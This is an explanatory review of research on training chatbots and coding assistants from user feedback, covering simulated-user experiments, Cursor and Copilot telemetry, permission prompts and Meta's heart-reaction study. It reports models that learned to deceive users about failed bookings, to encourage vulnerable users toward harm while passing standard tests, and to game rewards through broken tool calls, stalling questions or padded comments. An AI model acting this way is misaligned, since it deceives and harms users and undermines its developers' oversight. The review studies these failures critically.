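- In the political environment, users reveal their opinions in their questions and prefer answers that agree.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. The model told users who were thinking of drinking to go ahead, left out the risks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking environment, it learned to stop mentioning the error and to confirm bookings that did not exist. Sometimes it acted as if the tool had not failed, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather at the destination.

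Most people who ask a chatbot about their drinking probably do not want encouragement to drink, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users had short profiles that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The other profiles suggested an independent person who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated two users differently when only their character traits differed. The effect persisted when the model was not told that the vulnerable users were gullible.

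A company would struggle to notice this. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking environment the model stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making them, which the filter had trouble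 detecting. In the therapy and political environments, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice environment unrealistic. But they argue that a small minority of users is enough to change how the model behaves. If one user in fifty rewards encouragement to drink, and the model can identify that user, training will teach it to treat that user differently. The argument is weakest in assuming that the model can identify such users. The experiment supplied a profile with every conversation, and another model had written the profiles so that the two kinds of user would differ. A real chatbot may have to rely on fainter clues, although one that remembers past conversations has many.

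The booking result doesn't depend on a vulnerable minority of users, because no user can see the failed tool call. A real traveller would find out when the ticket didn't arrive, but only after the thumbs-up had been logged. This makes it the most convincing of the four results as evidence about a live product.

### Other models and other training methods

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the environments and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies to those users became.

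Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy environment (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) environments. The therapy and advice environments are similar enough that the researchers could change one into the other step by step. Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also explicitly stated the user's vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing that someone wants approval and giving it.

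The training method also matters. The version of KTO in the 2024 study picked the extremes from 160 conversations, so a single harmful reply that scored well could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and can reinforce only what the model already says fairly often. Safety training therefore offers some protection by making harmful answers rare from the start. Two models of 7 billion parameters without safety training behaved as badly in the therapy environment as the smallest chatbots.

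The 11 models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the experiments do not replicate the earlier result on newer models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used a newer model, Qwen3 14B, and found that repeatedly training it on its own answers weakened its refusals of harmful requests, even though well-meaning simulated users had praised it for refusing. The method differs too much from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to confirm the earlier result, but the finding suggests that removing bad feedback will not make repeated retraining safe.

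### Thanks for a task that failed

Users who cannot see a failure may reward it even when the model does nothing to manipulate them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small language models 30 tasks a day and retrained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result of the task.

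In a simulated online shop, where users knew whether they had received the right product, training on the true outcome raised the score from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. An early version of the judge counted polite remarks as approval. When one shopper whose purchase had failed thanked the assistant for trying and left, the judge gave that attempt the top score. Errors like this caused three of five runs to collapse after the first night, and the models then bought almost nothing.

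An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five runs with this judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were wrong. The cause is unknown. The improved judge also had an advantage in the shop, because its instructions included an example almost identical to the polite remark that the earlier version had misread.

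Kongsilp then moved the models to a customer-service test in which the customer cannot see the company's database. The judge read the customers' gratitude correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of its test tasks before training and 4% after 30 days. Training on the true outcome also reduced its success, to 13%, so some of the damage came from the nightly retraining itself. With only three runs per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The 80% failure rate is more informative, because it shows that sincere thanks are weak evidence of success when the customer can't check the work.

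### Complaints in real chat logs

Real users often react to a chatbot's answers during the conversation, and two large public datasets include these reactions. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models that people used for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS contains conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 of these conversations by hand and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

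Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and many of the praised answers in LMSYS were praised for breaking the chatbot's safety rules at the user's urging. Liu and colleagues used KTO again to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results.

The team then tried to use the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, was given users' complaints, such as a request for labels on a chart's axis, and rewrote the original answers to address them. For comparison, it also answered the same requests from scratch, without the complaints. The team trained the small models on each set of answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

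| Logs | Trained model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on complex ones. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Errors in finding the complaints may also have contributed. The software that searched the logs detected only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39%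 of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the feedback is useful and that the automated judges fail to recognise the improvement. To test this, they planted errors in good answers, such as a database command that deletes every account instead of only inactive ones. A large model repaired 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. A small model improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. With complaints from real conversations, the large model's repair rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

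The researchers next took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. For the real conversations, it chose the successful revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seems to miss the same errors that models fail to fix without help, and it overrates a tidier style.

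This weakens the case against user feedback, since a language model also scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests. It does not overturn their result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise individual answers and did not train any. A model that can read a complaint should be better at resolving it, so the higher success rates are partly built into the test. For the real conversations, another language model decided whether the problem was solved, and its verdicts matched human checkers' only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence from planted errors is stronger because agreement there was much higher, with a kappa of 0.81.

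Other studies did improve models by training on recorded complaints. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a version of WildChat in which users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Its method trains a model to prefer its own fresh answer to the one that drew the complaint. This raised the WildBench score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 55.1 to 58.3, while a rival method that used the praised answers as examples to follow lowered it to 44.0. The paper suggests that a fixed set of praised answers becomes outdated. Both results may also reflect the age of the logs. The recorded answers came from older GPT models, so a newer model may score lower when it imitates them and higher when it moves away from them.

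How widely a complaint should apply also matters. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a preference, and a model that learned from her complaint as a correction could start giving everyone vegan recipes. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into corrections that any good answer must satisfy, preferences that suit only some situations, and remarks with nothing to learn from. In real conversations, only about a fifth of the pieces were corrections, and more than two fifths were preferences. One component of their system learned the corrections as default behaviour, and a second learned when to apply a preference.

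The trained models improved on tests of following instructions and answering open questions. The gains were smaller when a single component learned from both kinds of feedback. This may explain Liu and colleagues' poor results on complex requests, since their training used every complaint to change how the model responded to all users.

### Simulated users, old logs and live products

Simulated users usually give more usable feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, and real users on 50.4%. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96.7% versus 54.0%. A training method that works with simulated users may therefore achieve much less with real ones.

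Better simulators may help. Most of these experiments create simulated users by instructing a model to act as one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained to track the user's satisfaction matched human ratings better than models that were only given instructions. Simulators trained on conversations without that tracking seemed to criticise answers unnecessarily.

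Even with a realistic simulator, researchers have to choose the most important numbers themselves. Williams and colleagues chose the 2%, so their experiment shows what training does if one user in fifty rewards harmful advice, but a company can't use it to estimate how many of its own users do. Simulations are most useful for exposing flaws in a training method before release. If a chatbot learns to fake bookings when simulated users can't see the error, its developer has good reason to check real bookings against the airline's records instead of relying on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

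Old logs contain real reactions, including the sarcasm and rule-breaking that simulators tend to leave out. But the users were reacting to a different model from the one trained on their data, so the log cannot show whether they would reward the retrained chatbot for flattering them. A log of driver interventions has the same gap, because it was recorded before the drivers got used to the improved car. Williams and colleagues could follow the cycle of retraining and user reaction over many rounds because their users were simulated. They considered repeating it with real people too costly and, in settings such as therapy, ethically doubtful.

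## Live training and telemetry in coding assistants

Some companies train their models on the behavior of people using the product that day, instead of on simulated users or old logs. Cursor described this live training in 2025 for Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In 2026 it described a similar method for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks.

### How Cursor trains Tab

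Tab makes a prediction whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it has to learn when a suggestion is worth showing as well as what to suggest. One solution is to add a second model that filters out suggestions the programmer is unlikely to accept. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had such a filter in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, it used 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

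Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing. In the simplified version they published, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that she accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and hold back the rest. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two rewards. One acceptance offsets three rejections, so the model breaks even when programmers accept one suggestion in four. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%.

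Training then uses a policy gradient method. The model's output is partly random, which lets the engineers see how users react to different suggestions. They adjust the parameters in the direction given by

average of *r*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model produces output *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction that makes this output more likely. A positive reward pushes the parameters in that direction and a negative reward pushes them the opposite way.

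The average has to weight outputs by how often the current model produces them. Each adjustment to the model changes those frequencies. Logs from the previous version then give too much weight to suggestions that the new model rarely makes, and may contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before taking the next training step, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

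The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the 28% is a relative increase and programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would show 79 suggestions in place of those 100, and programmers would still accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Almost all of the improvement would then come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. This helps anyone trying to concentrate, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that Tab gave programmers more code they wanted.

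### What the reward favours

A coding assistant might offer two suggestions, one that looks plausible but contains an error and another that is correct but uses a function most programmers don't recognise.

| Suggestion | Programmers accept | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | +0.15 |
| Correct but unfamiliar | 20% | −0.05 |

The simplified reward trains the model to show the wrong suggestion and withhold the correct one. As the correct suggestion appears less often, fewer programmers can accept it, so the log contains less evidence that could correct this behavior.

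Training would favour correct code if programmers checked more carefully. If they accepted the wrong suggestion 10% of the time and the correct one 50% of the time, the average rewards would be −0.15 and +0.25. Only checks made before pressing Tab affect the reward, because the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion even if the programmer finds the error ten minutes later.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of moving to another part of the code and suggesting more there. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a penalty for code that the programmer accepts and later deletes.

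They also do not define when an ignored suggestion becomes a rejected one. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces the method using the training software RLinf, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. This includes suggestions the programmer missed because she looked away to answer the phone. The RLinf team had too few real users to train on, so it used a language model to score the suggestions instead. The trained model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. This is good evidence that the training procedure works, but it doesn't test whether human acceptances make a good reward.

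### Composer and two cases of reward hacking

Composer is an agent, a model that can read files, edit them and run commands on its own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version for unexpected declines in performance and releases it if the results are good.

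Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different users different versions at the same time. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post does not give sample sizes or margins of error, or state how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count. The shorter wait may explain some of the drop in complaints.

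The engineers found two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples could not earn a negative reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The data were missing not at random, and the model had learned to control which examples were discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

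The other case was harder to spot because a good agent does ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply without any edits could not lose points for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not intervened. They noticed the problem while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

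### Can users expose cheating?

Cursor gives two reasons for training on real users. The first is that a simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, and live training removes the error this introduces. The second is that reward hacking is harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object when a model cheats, whereas a simulation would give it a higher score.

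The argument about simulation is convincing, given how much less usable real users' feedback was than simulated users' in Li and colleagues' comparison.

Cursor's examples give less support to the argument about cheating. The engineers discovered the needless questions by watching a graph of editing rates, and the post does not say that users' complaints exposed either problem. Engineers can also catch bad habits in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, during simulated training, began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal tool. The team noticed and added rewards to correct such habits.

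Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward accurately captures what users want, then raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Suppose Composer adds a feature that works but also opens a security hole. The user tries the feature, keeps the code and doesn't complain. By the published measures of persistence and dissatisfaction, this is a success. Users will object when they see an agent asking questions instead of getting the work done, but they can't object to an error they haven't noticed. As in the example of the invented car at the junction, a model could improve both measures by making its errors less noticeable.

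Other training signals can reduce this risk. Composer 2's main reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions, which rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. Automated tests can catch some errors that a busy user misses. Because Cursor combines several kinds of evidence, its products won't necessarily behave like the model in the invented example, which shows what users' reactions would teach if nothing else corrected them.

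### GitHub's changing measures of success

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, a closing bracket is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke.

GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) had similarly warned in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half. Suppose a programmer accepts a ten-line suggestion and rejects another, for an acceptance rate of 50%. If the tool splits the ten lines into two five-line suggestions, she accepts two out of three, and the rate rises to 67% for the same code.

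GitHub therefore also began to optimise other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. A later model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of that model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It does not identify which part of the reward caused the problem, but counting retained characters would favour comments, because they can't break the program and programmers have little reason to delete them.

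GitHub has also published results for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature similar to Cursor's Tab. The table compares three releases from 2025 with the version each one replaced. The last column multiplies the change in the share of opportunities where Copilot showed a suggestion by the change in the acceptance rate, assuming both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions per opportunity |
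|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

Developers had complained that the April model interrupted them too often, and the next two releases made fewer suggestions. As with Tab, the acceptance rate rose sharply while the number of accepted suggestions stayed level or fell slightly. The November release raised the acceptance rate the most, yet by this calculation programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before.

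GitHub trained this feature on recordings of volunteers inside the company editing code, not on customers' acceptances. It had first tried pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review, but these don't show the intermediate steps, and the model became too reluctant to touch unfinished code. The team later had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions. GitHub used customers' reactions at the end, in A/B tests that helped decide which version to release. It tested nearly 30 candidates over one summer and rejected them all. A company that keeps choosing the candidate with the best acceptance rate will still favour whatever pleases users at the moment of acceptance, although much more weakly than if it trained on every click.

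### What an acceptance means

Ziegler and colleagues asked whether acceptance reflects anything programmers value. They surveyed Copilot users about their productivity and matched 2,047 responses to telemetry. The acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other measure they tried, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between users.

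The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not predict perceived productivity. The researchers were surprised, but offered the plausible explanation that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites most of it. They also cautioned that feeling productive is different from being productive, and cited an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but did not finish their tasks measurably faster.

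The acceptance rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of suggestions. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% on weekends, mostly because of differences in who was coding and whether they were working at their usual times. More hobbyists could therefore raise a product's acceptance rate without any change to the model.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers were doing when they accepted a suggestion. They recorded 21 people at Microsoft working with Copilot, then had them watch the recordings and label what they were doing at each point. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity.

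Programmers sometimes accepted Copilot's suggestions before checking them. Some did this to see the code in its normal colours, because Copilot displayed suggestions in grey. Others accepted several lines in a row because a single line made no sense without the next. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted intending to check later, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. Copilot logs both kinds as acceptances, so the acceptance rate overstates how many suggestions people have approved. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many suggestions remain in the code after a period such as ten minutes.

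That correction is reasonable for measuring how much of the suggested code people keep, but Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a worse measure of how helpful users find the tool. Neither measure establishes that the code is correct, and more recent data show how poorly survival can indicate safety.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote almost all of the committed code, and 55.9% when humans and agents wrote it together. An automated scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the vibe-coded commits as in the jointly written ones.

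If a company rewarded its agent for code survival, vibe coding would earn the agent a higher score despite being less safe. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerability count makes the second explanation more plausible, but it doesn't settle the question, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects. The developers were also early adopters working in public, so they may not be typical.

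In the same logs, users of coding agents pushed back in 45.7% of turns, for example by reporting a failure or asking for a change, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. This is far more feedback than Meta's chatbot gets from heart reactions, and much of it includes an explanation. A company that trained on it would learn a good deal about what users wanted.

A coding assistant retrained on its users' corrections would probably learn less about hidden errors than about visible ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Developers can often spot such problems without examining every line.

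### How closely developers read the code

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people who develop software with AI. Only 25.0% thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Most relied on running the code and looking at the output. All but one had accepted AI code that was later found to have a subtle bug. A system that rewards acceptance would have counted that code as a success.

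Careful readers reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). This is consistent with reading catching errors, but careful readers may also differ in other ways, such as having more experience or easier projects.

Wu and colleagues' respondents described themselves as more diligent, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful review is a looser standard than reading every line, which may explain the difference. Even so, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Neither survey used a representative sample, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Researchers also can't use surveys to count the errors that nobody found, so they need controlled experiments with known errors.

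Agents run commands as well as write code, so developers have actions to check too. A command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about actions than other developers. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

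Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70%, compared with 43% of the others). Because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. Most encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without looking closely, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

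### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. The user's answer looks like a considered judgement, and a rejection is a clear correction. None of the studies described here shows a company using these answers as a training reward, but permission prompts are a good test of whether users supervise closely enough for their answers to be worth learning from.

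Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a separate study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. They could be right despite the high approval rate, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they are willing to say no, although a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

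A better test is whether people reject a dangerous command. Anthropic hired a research company to give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may do better on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if developers rejected several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve a large share.

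Inattention is only part of the problem, since the prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving everything in that script without seeing any of it. Even an attentive user could only guess whether the script was safe, and the log would record that guess as approval.

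People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

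This reading is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But the figures measure how often people interrupted, not what share of errors they caught. An agent that works without asking gives users more chances to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise even if they missed a larger share of its mistakes. The two groups may also differ from the start, because people who dislike the tool are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

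Interruptions would also be an ambiguous training signal. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied a correction or missing technical information, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone, so a company that penalised every interruption would sometimes penalise useful work.

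People may soon make fewer of these decisions. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and in August Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each instruction leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

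Cursor expects its feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This seems right for visible failures, since a user who returns after several hours can easily tell whether the feature she asked for exists. But she also has several hours of the agent's work to review, and if she checks only that the feature runs, her approval will also apply to all the work she hasn't checked.

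### The limits of company reports

Companies that train on corrections have data no outsider can collect, but they choose which results to publish. Cursor reports acceptance, persistence, complaints and speed for its live-trained models, and GitHub reports similar measures for Copilot. Neither company reports how many bugs or security problems users accepted before and after the training. Cursor also tests its models on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. These tasks are more realistic than those in many public tests, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known ones. But Cursor's engineers may not work like its customers, and outsiders can't run the test to check the scores.

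The raw telemetry is usually confidential, even when academics are involved. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a long-term study of developers' logs, released its statistical results, but agreements with its industry partner prevented it from releasing the logs. Without such data, nobody outside Cursor can find out whether programmers later deleted more or fewer of the suggestions they had accepted from the new Tab model. SWE-chat shows that such data can be published when developers agree, but its public projects provide little evidence about confidential commercial code.

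Most of these measures also cover only a short time. Tab's training cycle lasts at most two hours, Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and Ziegler and colleagues followed suggestions for ten minutes. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions could not establish whether people later used the code or threw it away. A bug that appears in March may come from a suggestion that someone accepted in January, and the model will have been retrained many times in between.

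Some telemetry covers longer periods. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent on reviews, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Many things changed in these teams at once, so we can't conclude from the figures that training on acceptances caused the increase. But they do measure the kind of problem that appears only after a programmer has accepted the code, too late to affect a reward based on that acceptance.

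## Live training on ratings in chatbots

A programmer can test an assistant's code by running it, but people who ask a chatbot for advice or company usually have no such test, so their ratings depend more on how an answer makes them feel. Meta studied the effect of training on such ratings in a controlled experiment with heart reactions. OpenAI encountered the effect in April 2025, when it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days.

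### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction. To check the last condition, they looked at whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, allowing for how many messages and image requests they sent that day. When the share of answers that a user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

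People who like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often, so the link between hearts and retention doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn hearts would keep more users. The published results of Meta's later test don't include retention. A difference of ten percentage points is also very large when only about 0.1% of messages get a heart.

Hearts were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. The reward model scored a message that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. Its average score also correlated strongly (0.95) with the actual change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts.

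Han and colleagues conclude that a company can use such a reward model to block releases that users would like less. That seems right if hearts are the measure of what users like, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a friendlier chatbot that made more mistakes could pass the check.

### Three chatbots with different weights

The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B, changing only the weight of the predicted heart in the reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, both learned from expert annotators, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training made it more likely to produce the highest-scoring one. A penalty limited how far it could move from the original model.

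Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in tests | Answers with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% interval for the moderate version's increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The moderate version's true effect could therefore be zero. The evidence for the aggressive version's increase is much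 stronger, with an interval from about 19% to 37%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Reward models of this type convert a difference in scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline. By this formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. These estimates are rough because they come from applying the formula to average scores. The loss is modest in any single conversation, but it would make a company's product noticeably worse if it occurred in every conversation.

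The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The paper gives no margin of error for this increase, so it may be noise. Its introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is fair for the moderate version but generous for the aggressive one.

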